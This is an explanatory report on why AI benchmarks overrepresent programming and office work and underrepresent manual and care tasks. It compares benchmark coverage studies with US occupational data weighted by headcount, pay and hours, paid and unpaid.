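# Why AI capability benchmarks overrepresent professional work and underrepresent manual and care tasks

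## Benchmarks, occupations and what it means to represent work

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers use the scores to decide whether a change has improved a model. Employers, economists and governments often use the same scores to judge how much of people's work AI can do, and that judgment depends on which kinds of work the tasks come from. Benchmarks draw most heavily on programming, followed by other desk work. Few include cleaning, driving, building, cooking, nursing or childcare, although much of the workforce does these jobs.

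SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, has 2,294 tasks. In each one, the system has to fix a problem in a real software project that somebody reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. SWE-Bench Pro, a later set with longer problems, has another 731. Home care aides help ill or disabled people wash, dress, eat and move around. The US had about 4.3 million home health and personal care aides in 2024, according to O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total, and none of the benchmarks is about home care. The closest are two sets of physical tasks, one with 50 everyday activities in a simulator and one with 440 tasks from field work. On a generous reading, WebShop, a set of 12,251 online shopping tasks, also overlaps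 with buying a client's groceries.

### How a benchmark produces a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match. If the correct answer is 18, a system that answers 17 gets no credit. The benchmark score is the share of items answered correctly.

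Exact match is the most common way to score. Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and 40.7% used nothing else. Some benchmarks give partial credit. Another language model judges at least some of the answers in 17.1%, and human raters do so in 13.0%. Exact match takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute, but it requires a correct answer that can be written down in advance, and it's hard to see what that would be for a care task such as giving someone a bath.

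Every benchmark also leaves out nearly all the items that it could have contained, so its items are a sample, whether or not anyone thought of them that way. Only 17.1% of the reviewed benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and 12.3% took all their items from whatever datasets were easy to get. The choice can distort a result in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the case of a mathematics exam that bans calculators: its authors pick numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score on it is weak evidence about arithmetic with large numbers. (The review stops at papers from 2024, and practice may have improved since.)

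GSM8K is a set of questions, each with one answer. In an agentic benchmark, the system works in an environment such as a web browser or a computer desktop, and chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. SWE-bench is agentic because the system can open files, edit them and run the program before it submits anything. The score usually depends on the final result. *JobBench* (2026), which introduces its own workplace benchmark, describes agentic benchmarks as scoring whether the system can reach a target state, such as a shopping basket containing the right item.

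Scores on agentic tasks may not measure the whole job, even though these tasks look much more like work than exam questions do. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for caution. First, a task may cover only one stage of the work. SWE-bench, for example, leaves out code review and deployment, which come after the fix. Second, the scoring may cover only part of what the system hands in. In one task from APEX-SWE, another software benchmark, the system has to write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file ends up in the right place, but none compares the file with the list. Hua and colleagues checked all 25 public tasks of this type and found 13 in which a system could corrupt the data and still pass.

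A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could help cause severe harm, for example through biology, hacking or automated AI research. Like a benchmark, it can be a question set or an agentic task, but evaluators use the results differently. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and found that benchmark results are typically averages over many items, while safety evaluations often concentrate on extreme cases. Evaluators may spend hours trying to provoke the system into doing something harmful, a practice known as red-teaming. A system that breaks into a server once in 100 attempts would get a very low benchmark score of 1%, but that one success shows that it can break into servers.

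### How US statistics describe work

Judging whether a benchmark represents work requires a list of the work people do. The United States has an unusually detailed one in its official occupational classification, which distinguishes jobs from occupations. A job is the set of activities one person performs, and an occupation is a group of similar jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* gives the example of a "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse", who is classified under Registered Nurses along with nurses on other wards and in other hospitals. The classification has 867 detailed occupations, which it combines in stages into 23 major groups, such as legal, construction and extraction, or healthcare support. These major groups are also called job families, and there are 22 of them when the military is left out.

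O*NET has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with data, and more than 19,000 statements of tasks that people in those occupations perform. The Department of Labor gets most of this data from surveys of workers and in some cases adds the views of occupational experts. Respondents rate how important each task is to the occupation from one to five, and the public website converts the average to a score out of 100.

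For home health aides, the three core tasks with the highest scores in O*NET's *Home Health Aides* are:

- keeping records of the patient's care and condition, and reporting problems (87)
- helping patients in and out of beds, baths, wheelchairs and cars, and with dressing and grooming (85)
- bathing patients (82)

The task at the top is paperwork. A benchmark author could easily write a decent test of it by supplying the notes from a visit and asking for the record. But among the general activities on the same page, "working with computers" scores only 23, while "assisting and caring for others" scores 94. A test of record-keeping would be relevant to home care but would miss most of the work.

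The list also has gaps. The current page for home health aides includes feeding patients and helping them use the toilet as new tasks, but neither has an importance score yet. Analysts who weight tasks by importance tend to drop unrated ones. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of the instructions people write for AI agents, therefore kept only 17,951 of 18,797 task statements and lost 26 occupations entirely. Applying the same rule to home health aides would exclude both of these care tasks.

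A larger gap is unpaid work. The classification covers only work for pay or profit, so a daughter who bathes her father every morning has no occupation in the statistics, even though she does the same task as a paid aide. Most studies that match benchmarks to work also use these American categories, and their results may not carry over to countries with more farming or more care within families.

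### Professional, manual and care tasks

Professional work usually requires a degree or a licence and mainly produces documents, analysis, code or advice. It overlaps heavily with what Hua and colleagues call knowledge work, in which knowledge is both the material and the output. A professional task is a piece of professional work, such as drafting a contract or interpreting a scan. A manual task, such as laying bricks, driving a van or clearing a drain, means moving, shaping, repairing or operating physical things. A care task, paid or unpaid, meets another person's bodily, emotional or developmental needs, usually in their presence. Examples include feeding a patient, calming a frightened one and teaching a toddler to use a spoon.

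A digital task is one that a person can do entirely on a computer. Most professional tasks are digital or close to it, while most manual and care tasks are not. Some care tasks can become digital, as when a counsellor sees clients by video call.

These are categories of tasks, and few occupations fall wholly inside one of them. Nursing is the clearest case. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses*, nurses record medical histories and observations, operate medical equipment, often lift and move patients, and give patients and families emotional support. Charting is professional work, operating equipment is manual work, and comforting a family is care. Lifting a patient out of bed is both manual work and care, because it takes the skills of moving a heavy object and the patient may be in pain. Nursing also requires a licence, so it is formally a profession. Yet 93.0%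 of nurses had to work in low postures such as crouching or kneeling, and only 1.1% had jobs that routinely allowed telework, according to 2025 survey figures in the Bureau's *Registered nurses*.

Official statistics obscure this mixture. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classification principles*, a worker whose job fits more than one occupation is counted in the one that requires the highest skill, and time spent matters only when the skill requirements are equal. A manager who spends most of the week selling may therefore still count as a manager. The rule makes sense for producing consistent counts, but it makes occupational titles a poor guide to how workers spend their time.

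Benchmark labels have the same weakness. As Hua and colleagues note, a benchmark can carry the name of a whole profession but sample only a small fraction of its work. Ten items on summarising patient charts may be labelled "nursing", and a reader who sees a high score next to that word will probably assume it covers more than summaries. Sorting individual tasks is better than sorting occupations, but it doesn't remove the problem. Wang and colleagues had a language model label every task in their taxonomy as digital or physical, which works for debugging and bricklaying. But one of a home health aide's tasks is to entertain, talk with or read aloud to patients to keep them mentally alert, and neither label captures what would make someone good at it.

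### Finding a limit and estimating a share

Burden and colleagues observe that different groups mean different things by "capability evaluation". Developers and regulators want to know whether a system is safe to release, while organisations that might adopt it want to know whether it can automate particular tasks of theirs. More generally, testing to find the limit of what a system can do differs from testing to estimate how much of the economy's work it can do.

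To find the limit of a system's ability, evaluators pick the hardest tasks they can score and see where it fails. These tasks don't have to resemble anyone's working week. Adding items about waiting tables, in proportion to the number of people who do that work, wouldn't help evaluators learn whether a system can design a new attack on a computer network. They do have to choose the right kind of task, because a system's limit in one area may be a poor guide to its limit in another. A system that can fix any bug in any program may still be unable to get a patient out of a bath, and testing it on harder programming tasks won't show whether it can.

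Estimating what share of the economy's work a system can complete is like election polling in that it requires a representative sample. Suppose we divide all work into groups. If w is a group's share of the work and p is the share of that group's tasks that the system can complete, then the share of all work it can complete is the sum of w × p over the groups. A benchmark average is instead the sum of b × p, where b is the group's share of the benchmark's items. Except by coincidence, the two sums are equal only when b equals w in every group or p is the same in every group.

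The error can be large. Suppose programming is 10% of the work in an invented economy, and a system can do 80% of programming tasks and 20% of everything else. The system can do 26% of the economy's work, but it scores 74% on a benchmark where 90% of the items are programming tasks. If the benchmark has a reasonable number of items from every group, an analyst can correct the score afterwards by weighting each group by its share of the work. If a group has no items, there is no success rate p to weight, which is roughly the situation for home care in Wang and colleagues' collection.

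Getting the shares right would not be enough to represent work. Wang and colleagues distinguish a task that is relevant to an occupation from one that represents it, with the scope, context and complexity that the work has in practice. Writing an assessment from a folder of preselected documents is easier than finding the documents in an archive first, and arguably a different piece of work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

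SWE-bench is meant to test whether language models can resolve GitHub issues, so none of this is a defect in it. The problem arises when a reader treats a score on such a test as an estimate for the whole economy. The next sections count the work in the US economy, compare it with what benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations contain, and examine the causes of the gap. Later sections correct a forecast of automation, consider how prepared employers, care services and governments are, and explain how to test manual and care work within an evaluation that represents the economy.

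## Deciding how to count work in the economy

To say that a benchmark is skewed, an analyst needs some measure of the work it should reflect. The analyst could count workers, their total pay, or the hours they spend on each task, and could include or exclude unpaid work. The choice matters a great deal for care, which employs many people at low pay and also takes up many unpaid hours in private homes.

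### Counting workers

Counting workers by headcount gives a cleaner the same weight as a surgeon. Headcount suits questions about how many people a technology might affect, and the figures are easy to find. For the United States, the usual source is a survey of about 1.1 million workplaces. Its latest results, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), put total employment at 155.5 million in May 2025.

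In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026), the groups that do mostly manual or care work add up to 41.5% of employees. They are transport and food service (8.8% each), production (5.5%), healthcare support (5.1%), construction (4.1%), repair (3.9%), cleaning and grounds maintenance (2.9%), personal care (2.1%), and farming (0.3%). This total excludes healthcare practitioners (6.3%), a group that includes surgeons, registered nurses, and pharmacy technicians. By comparison, computing has 3.4% of employees and legal work 0.8%.

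Home health and personal care aides are the largest occupation, with 4.3 million employees. Retail salespersons and fast food workers follow with 3.9 million each. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 4.0 million aides a year earlier, so the figure of "almost 4 million" is out of date.

The survey leaves out the self-employed, unpaid family workers and people who work for private households, so it counts an aide employed by an agency but not one whom a family hires directly. It also leaves out most farms, so the 0.3% for farming is far too low. It counts part-time and full-time employees equally, so someone who works two mornings a week has the same weight as someone who works 50 hours.

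### Weighting by pay

The wage bill is the number of workers in an occupation multiplied by their pay. It is the natural measure for an investor or a finance ministry, because it shows roughly how much employers spend on the work that a system might take over. Multiplying the Bureau's headcounts by its mean annual wages gives these shares:

| Job family | Share of employees | Share of wage bill |
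|---|---|---|
| Management | 7.2% | 14.9% |
| Business and financial operations | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Educational instruction and library | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Construction and extraction | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Architecture and engineering | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Life, physical and social science | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| The other 14 families together | 64% | 47% |

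The 14 occupational families in the last row include food service, transport, production, healthcare support, personal care and cleaning, along with sales, office work and the small, well-paid legal family. Their pay averages about $51,000 a year, compared with $69,770 for all employees. Of the ten largest occupations, only registered nurses and general and operations managers earn more than the mean for all employees.

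The choice of measure can change which occupation counts as larger. There are 4.3 million care aides and 1.69 million software developers. But aides earn an average of $36,120 a year and developers earn $148,100, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025*. Total wages are therefore about $155 billion for aides and $250 billion for developers. Aides account for 2.8% of the total by headcount but 1.4% by pay, while developers account for 1.1% by headcount and 2.3% by pay.

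Suppose a test has 100 tasks, two from home care and two from software development. A group's representation ratio is its share of the test's tasks divided by its share of the work, so a ratio of 1 means the group is represented proportionally. If work is measured by headcount, the ratio is 0.7 for home care and 1.8 for software, so home care is underrepresented and software is overrepresented. If work is measured by wage bill, the ratios are 1.4 for home care and 0.9 for software, and the result is reversed.

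Even the $155 billion estimate is probably too high. For most occupations, the Bureau calculates annual pay by multiplying the hourly wage by 2,080 hours, a full-time year. If aides worked 30 hours a week on average, their wage bill would be about $116 billion, less than half that of full-time developers.

A more basic objection to weighting by pay is that wages also depend on licensing rules, bargaining power and, in care, often on public spending, as well as on how much the work matters. A wage-weighted test could leave out most home care and still cover most of what employers pay in wages. That omission is acceptable for estimating employers' savings, but not for judging whether AI could look after an ageing population.

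### Counting hours, paid and unpaid

Counting hours accounts for part-time work properly and gives an hour of bathing a patient the same weight as an hour of programming. It also allows unpaid work to be included. Employer surveys don't cover this work, so statisticians use time-use surveys, which ask people how they spent a particular day. The Bureau has run one, the American Time Use Survey, for more than two decades. The survey found that about 37 million people in the US provided unpaid eldercare in 2021–22.

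The table below adds hours to the comparison of aides and developers. Its last two rows are only illustrations, based on the assumption that aides work 30 hours a week, developers work 40, and unpaid carers average one hour of care a day.

| Measure | Care aides | Software developers | Aides relative to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 4.3 million | 1.7 million | 2.5 times |
| Wage bill | $155 billion | $250 billion | 0.6 times |
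| Paid hours a week | 129 million | 68 million | 1.9 times |
| Paid hours plus unpaid eldercare | 388 million | 68 million | 5.7 times |

The last row leaves out volunteers who write software, but they would have to work a very large number of hours to close the gap. The row also leaves out childcare and the care of younger disabled people.

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, estimated in *Care Work and Care Jobs for the Future of Decent Work* (2018) that people worldwide do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work a day, the equivalent of 2 billion people working eight hours a day. The estimate draws on time-use surveys from 64 countries and counts housework as care. Most of the hours go to cooking, cleaning and other housework, and a much smaller part to looking after someone directly. Valued at the local minimum wage, the work came to about 9% of world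 output, whereas a measure based on wages paid would count it as zero.

Whether unpaid work belongs in the count depends on what the count is for. A parent who reads to a child at bedtime may not want to hand the job over, and no employer would save anything if a machine did it. But a government planning care for older people can't leave out the relatives who already provide most of it. If a daughter stops bathing her father because she has to go back to work, somebody else has to do it, and the demand for paid care rises even though the amount of care hasn't changed.

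Weights based on American employment also suit many other countries poorly. Roughly a quarter of the world's workers are in agriculture, by the International Labour Organization's estimates, compared with less than 2% in the United States. An evaluation weighted by the Bureau's job families would give farming 0.3% of its items. In a country where a third of workers farm, that evaluation would almost completely miss the largest kind of work, and most of the missing tasks would be manual.

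### What the task lists leave out

Benchmarks test tasks, so an analyst who wants to weight them by hours has to divide each occupation's hours among its tasks, which requires a good list of tasks. O*NET has the standard list, but its data collection method is slow to capture new work. As *Where can AI be used?* (2026) explains, the questionnaire shows workers the tasks already associated with their occupation and asks how important each one is. Workers can give an obsolete task a low rating, but they can't use the ratings to report a task that isn't on the list.

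O*NET's samples are also small. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) criticises the database for this and for its infrequent updates. The example entry in O*NET's *Task Statements*, a task from one engineering occupation, is based on 20 respondents.

*TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026) builds new task lists from workers' own accounts of what they do. According to *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026), the team interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and collected 2,726 reports of tasks. They used AI to help merge these into 202 task statements, which analysts at the O*NET Center accepted. Another 318 people from the same occupations then rated the statements for relevance and importance. Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing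 description.

A second check suggests that O*NET misses less than two-fifths of the work. The team searched both inventories for tasks reported by workers whose interviews had not been used to build the lists. TaskNet covered 89% of these tasks and O*NET covered 79%, so many of the 79 new statements may describe less common tasks or split the work more finely. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026), TaskNet in turn matched only 75% of the 118 tasks that O*NET lists for these occupations, leaving about 30 unmatched. TaskNet covered 72.5% of the activities named in job advertisements, and O*NET covered 70.2%.

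Adding the missing tasks raised some estimates of how much AI could affect an occupation and lowered others, so the gaps in O*NET don't bias the estimates in one known direction. Some of the new tasks are desk work created by AI, such as designing prompts in software engineering and reviewing AI-generated legal material. The study covered only six of more than 900 occupations, so it can't show how much O*NET misses in home care or roofing. The gap there could well be larger, since O*NET only recently added feeding patients and helping them use the toilet to its task list for home health aides.

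### Estimating how long each task takes

Even a complete list doesn't say how workers divide their day. O*NET records how often workers perform a task but not how long it takes, and the American Time Use Survey's categories are too broad to separate one work task from another. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, fill the gap with a calculation that covers 876 occupations and nearly 18,000 tasks. The time spent on a task is

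time per day = times performed per day × duration of one instance.

The first factor comes from O*NET's surveys. An answer of "hourly or more" counts as seven times a day, "several times daily" as two, and "daily" as one, with smaller fractions for rarer tasks. When the team asked a language model directly for the duration of each task, the answers added up to more hours than people work. The team therefore gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the easier job of judging, for every pair of tasks in an occupation, which one takes longer to do once. The team threw out ties and low-confidence answers, then ranked the tasks by their wins and losses in the remaining comparisons.

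A linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints, then turns the ranking into hours. The durations have to follow the ranking, with a minimum gap between neighbouring tasks, and add up to seven hours a day, which leaves an eighth hour for breaks and anything O*NET doesn't list. If several solutions remain, the program chooses the one with the largest difference between the longest and shortest tasks.

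That last rule can matter a lot. In an invented job with two tasks, one is done seven times a day and the other, which takes longer, is done once. Without the minimum gap, the constraints allow the second task to take anything from 53 minutes to the whole seven hours, and the program would pick seven hours. Real occupations have many more tasks, and the ranking narrows the possibilities considerably. A different rule, which aimed for a more even split of the day, gave much the same main results.

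Weighting tasks by the time they take gives sharply different estimates of exposure than counting tasks does. Exposure is how far a technology's abilities overlap with an occupation's tasks, and it isn't a forecast of job loss. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks are exposed to language models, including writing treatment plans and keeping records, but these tasks take only 16% of working time. A benchmark could therefore cover nearly half the occupation's tasks and miss five-sixths of the working day. For forest and conservation workers, exposed tasks are 29% of the total but take about 4% of working time, because cutting trees and driving bulldozers take up most of the day. For actuaries, the share rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of time, because they spend most of their time on a few long analytical tasks.

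These numbers are more trustworthy for some occupations than others. The team recruited 86 workers to rank the tasks in their own jobs by duration, kept the 52 who passed its quality checks, and compared their rankings with the program's. The correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was statistically significant in four of five occupations. The program's rankings matched the workers' about as closely as a typical worker's matched the consensus of colleagues. But the five occupations were human resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives, none of whom do mainly manual or care work. The workers' rankings were also based on opinion, since nobody timed the tasks.

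Other checks gave mixed results. For 64% of occupations, no solution satisfied the whole ranking, and the team had to drop part of it, starting with the shortest tasks. The estimates correlate at 0.55 with an earlier set made by asking a language model directly for time shares. This is somewhat reassuring, but both sets rely on language models and could share the same mistakes.

Care work fits the method's assumptions especially badly. The calculation assumes that workers do one task at a time, but an aide who is bathing a patient may also be chatting to keep the patient alert and looking for sores. Counting all of that time as bathing hides the other two tasks, and splitting it between them understates all three. The method also relies on survey data about how often tasks are done, so a task that O*NET has listed but not yet surveyed gets no hours. The resulting time shares distinguish large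 tasks from small ones reasonably well for desk jobs, but they are closer to informed guesses for home care, where a diary study of a few hundred aides would be more useful than another round of comparisons by a language model.

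## Matching benchmark tasks to occupations and measuring the gap

Comparing benchmarks with the workforce requires sorting benchmark items into the job categories that statisticians use. Benchmark developers rarely do this. An item may involve fixing a bug or booking a flight, with no indication of whose job that would be. Three audits published in 2026 sort the items using O*NET. All three show that benchmarks favour computing and office tasks and include hardly any manual work, but their coverage figures range from 5% to 85%, mainly because the audits count different things.

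### Choosing benchmarks and labelling their items

Wang and colleagues included a benchmark if it was agentic and at least some of its tasks resembled real work. Many of the 72,342 tasks in the 43 benchmarks they chose are near-duplicates, so the team drew tasks in random batches of five and stopped once further batches added almost no new categories. This gave them about 300 tasks from most of the large benchmarks, and 10,288 in total.

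Sampling saved money, but it also changed how much each benchmark counts. ColBench (programming), WorkArena (office software) and WebShop (shopping) make up 68% of the 72,342 tasks but only 14% of the sample, so counting every task equally could give quite different percentages from those published. As a check, the team shuffled the sampled tasks 500 times, and the procedure stopped at about the same point each time. But because the check used only sampled tasks, it couldn't reveal an unusual kind of work among the 16,533 WorkArena tasks left out of the sample.

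GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then labelled each sampled task using two lists built from O*NET. One list divides work into 23 job families, then into occupations and tasks. The other divides it into four broad kinds of activity, then nine groups, then 41 activities, such as "getting information" or "assisting and caring for others". The model had to pick every category that applied. For example, a task to chart last month's sales from a spreadsheet could be labelled as both sales and office support on the first list, and as both analysing data and working with computers on the second.

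GPT-5 found at least one job family for 91.2% of the tasks and at least one activity for 95.5%. Most tasks got more than one family, so the 10,288 tasks produced 19,179 family labels. (The paper calls these labels "examples", which makes the sample sound almost twice as large as it was.)

Labelling tasks from text alone can misclassify them. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which estimates how far AI overlaps with each occupation, points out that a task may read as suitable for AI but depend in practice on physical access or real-time interaction. For the same reason, a benchmark can be credited with covering work it doesn't test. An item that asks for a written bathing plan could match a home health aide's task list, even though it doesn't test whether the system can bathe someone.

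### Checking a sample by hand

To check GPT-5's accuracy, Wang and colleagues drew 90 items at random and had two people judge its labels. Each set of labels could be fully correct, fully wrong, correct but incomplete, or partly superfluous. Agreement with GPT-5 was 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for activities. The paper's appendix describes the check differently, with 20 items from each benchmark, three graduate students, and agreement of 92% and 93%. There may have been two rounds of checking.

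Some of the disagreements have no right answer. For example, building a music recommendation system could belong to computing because it takes programming, or to media because of its subject. Wang and colleagues found that most of these cases came from ColBench and GAIA (a set of questions for AI assistants), whose tasks are only loosely related to anyone's job.

Agreement of 90% is good enough for the large categories but is weak evidence that the small ones are accurate. Only 0.3% of the labels are for legal work, so a random sample of 90 items would contain, on average, about half a legal label. Errors in the large categories can also greatly change the size of the small ones. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study for AI developers, counts 8,622 computing labels. If a tenth of them (about 860) were wrong, and a third of those really belonged to management,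 management's share of all labels would roughly double, from 1.4% to 2.9%.

A better check would show which categories the model confuses. McKay, Putka and Lewis (2026), in *An AI-Based Process for Content Tagging References in the O*NET Reference List*, describe such a check for a similar problem, sorting publications that use O*NET by subject. They ran the same model repeatedly on 180 publications to see whether its answers changed, had four experts label the same publications, and tabulated where the model and the experts differed. For benchmarks, it would also help to check equal numbers of items from each job family, so that legal work is checked as thoroughly as programming.

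### Measuring coverage

Wang and colleagues define coverage as the share of branches in a list that have at least one benchmark item. Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the branches in the list of occupations and 85.4% of those in the list of activities.

The 56.5% figure seems to be the share of job families that benchmarks cover, not the share of occupations. Thirteen of 23 job families is 56.5%, and 35 of 41 activities is 85.4%. The job-family figures for the individual benchmarks are also all multiples of 1/23. One item seems to be enough for a whole family to count as covered, however many occupations it contains. For example, an item about a pharmacy aide's stock list would cover healthcare support, the family that includes home health and personal care aides. The figure is easy to misread, and *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* describes it as 56.5% of "work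 activities" rather than job families.

GDPval, a set of 220 workplace tasks from OpenAI, covers the most on both lists, with 11 families and 24 activities. SWE-bench covers three families and seven activities. Three of the activity percentages don't correspond to a whole number of the 41 activities. For TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks, the figure is 44.4%, which is four of the nine broader groups. OfficeBench's 43.9% is slightly lower but represents a much broader range, 18 of the 41 activities.

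Coverage also ignores how many items each occupational family has. If a collection has 10,000 programming items and one roofing item, it covers both families, and adding another 10,000 programming items wouldn't change the coverage figure. An analyst needs the representation ratio to see the imbalance.

### Working out a representation ratio for computing

One item can belong to several families, so the ratio has to use computing's share of labels in place of its share of items. Computing has 8,622 of the 19,179 labels, or 45%. Wang and colleagues give its share of US employment as 7.6%, so the ratio would be 45 ÷ 7.6, or about 6.

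The 7.6% is about twice the official figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put computing at 3.4% of employees in May 2024, and Wang and colleagues used data from that year. With 3.4% instead of 7.6%, the ratio is about 13.

The worker counts don't seem to explain the difference. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* reports the study's counts as 5.2 million people in computing, 18.2 million in office support and 11 million in management, which all fit the official shares. A different survey wouldn't explain it either, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey counts about 6.5 million computing workers, still only about 4% of employment. Computing's share of the wage bill, 5.8%, is also too low to explain it.

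If 5.2 million workers were 7.6% of the total, the total would be about 68 million, less than half of US employment. The team may have divided by digital employment only, since it used its digital and physical task labels to estimate how much of the work in each job family is digital. This is a guess, but it would make both figures meaningful, because computing would be overrepresented about 6 times relative to digital work and 13 times relative to all work. However, the project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, states that 92.4% of human employment lies outside programming, when by the official count at least 96.6% does.

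The same calculation for other families, with the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2025, gives:

| Job family | Share of labels | Share of employees | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 45% | 3.4% | 13 |
| Office and administrative support | 17% | 11.4% | 1.5 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.4 |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| Management | 1.4% | 7.2% | 0.2 |

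Weighting by pay narrows the gap for computing, whose ratio falls from 13 to about 8, but widens it for management, whose ratio falls from 0.2 to 0.1 because managers earn so much.

The label counts are somewhat uncertain. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* gives management 676 labels, or 3.5% of the total, while the paper has 1.4%. The higher figure would raise management's ratio to 0.5. The counts for computing and office support come from the same summary, so they could also be too high. But even if computing's count were inflated by the same factor, its ratio would still be about 5.

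The labels may also overstate the share of computing tasks. When each item counts at most once per family, as in Wang and colleagues' measure, 84% of the sampled items have a computing label, but only a quarter of the sample comes from software engineering benchmarks. Much of the rest takes place in web browsers and office programs, and GPT-5 may have labelled some of it as computing because the AI system has to use a computer.

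### Looking beyond programming

The benchmarks overrepresent programming and, to a lesser degree, office work, but they neglect some of the best-paid professions along with the manual trades. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of the work in management is digital, as is 70% in legal occupations and 71% in architecture and engineering, yet each of these occupational families has at most 1.4% of the labels. The digital part of management alone comes to about 6% of US employment, more than four times management's share of the labels.

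The labels are also unevenly spread across activities, with "getting information" and "working with computers" accounting for a large part of them. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the two activities' shares of employment, 3.1% and 2.4%. (The paper also gives their combined share as less than 5%, but the two figures add up to 5.5%.) The contrast is weaker than it sounds because of how the team calculated these shares. They weighted each occupation's workforce by how important the activity is to the job, then compared the totals. If all 41 activities were equally important in every occupation, each would get 2.4%. Working with computers is therefore about average and getting information is above average, so a balanced benchmark would include plenty of both.

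A more serious problem is that few benchmark tasks involve "interacting with others", one of the four broad kinds of activity. It includes negotiating, training, advising and caring for people, and almost every occupation involves some of it. Only two of the 43 benchmarks, Sotopia and STSS, are mainly about social situations, and they account for 3% of the sampled items. In both, the system interacts with simulated people.

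The two benchmarks of physical tasks supply another 3% of the sample. The team looked for more among robotics benchmarks but rejected most. Many test basic movements such as grasping or pushing, which are too small to match a task in O*NET. Others show the robot a picture of the goal, so there is no written instruction for a language model to label. The shortage of physical tasks therefore comes partly from the method, since researchers do test robots but few of their tests resemble job tasks. Wang and colleagues advise caution about their own results for physical work.

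Benchmarks with so few physical tasks can still cover 35 of the 41 O*NET activities because many of these activities can be either digital or physical. "Inspecting equipment, structures or materials" could mean crawling under a house to look for rot or examining a photograph of a pipe, and a benchmark task of either kind would cover the activity.

The problem is easy to see in a much larger collection that also includes question sets. To help banks choose AI models, Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, sorted 452 benchmarks into the same 41 activities, labelling whole benchmarks instead of single items. "Inspecting equipment, structures or materials" has 107 benchmarks, many of which test whether a system can read charts, documents or screenshots. "Assisting and caring for others" has 21, none of which involves looking after anybody. Two of the 21 are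 versions of HealthBench, a set of conversations about health, and nine are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. The 21 also include a translation test and a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

Even with such generous labels, Hudson's collection covers only 24 of the 41 activities. "Processing information" has 328 benchmarks, while "performing general physical activities", "operating vehicles", "coaching and developing others" and "resolving conflicts and negotiating" have none. The count of 452 is also inflated because it includes different versions of the same test separately.

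### Requiring more than one item

A single benchmark item is weak evidence about any kind of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026) counts an O*NET task as covered only if at least five benchmark items match it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks is. The map draws on 29 agentic benchmarks and uses the labelling method of Wang and colleagues. Experts checked the labels on some of the benchmarks.

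By this standard, benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 23% and 5%. Six of the 22 civilian job families have no covered occupation at all. Mercor lists the results for 12 families, and subtracting them from the total gives the last row of this table:

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Community and social service | 10 of 14 | 71% |
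| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial operations | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative support | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Engineering, sales, arts and science together | 53 of 178 | 30% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |
| The ten other families together | 15 of 382 | 4% |

The ten families in the last row are construction, production, repair, transport, farming, cleaning, food service, protective service, personal care and healthcare support. Together they account for about 44% of US employees. The six families with nothing covered must all be among these ten.

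Benchmarks can cover an occupation and still leave most of its tasks untested. The 924 tasks average between four and five per covered occupation, while O*NET lists about 20 for the average occupation. The high figure for community and social service, which includes social workers and counsellors, could come entirely from writing reports and planning programmes. Testing can be narrow even when a benchmark has many items for an occupation. In the business benchmark from *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), 114 items relate to the work of economists but cover only two of the ten relevant activities, and 117 items for purchasing coordinators cover only one of ten.

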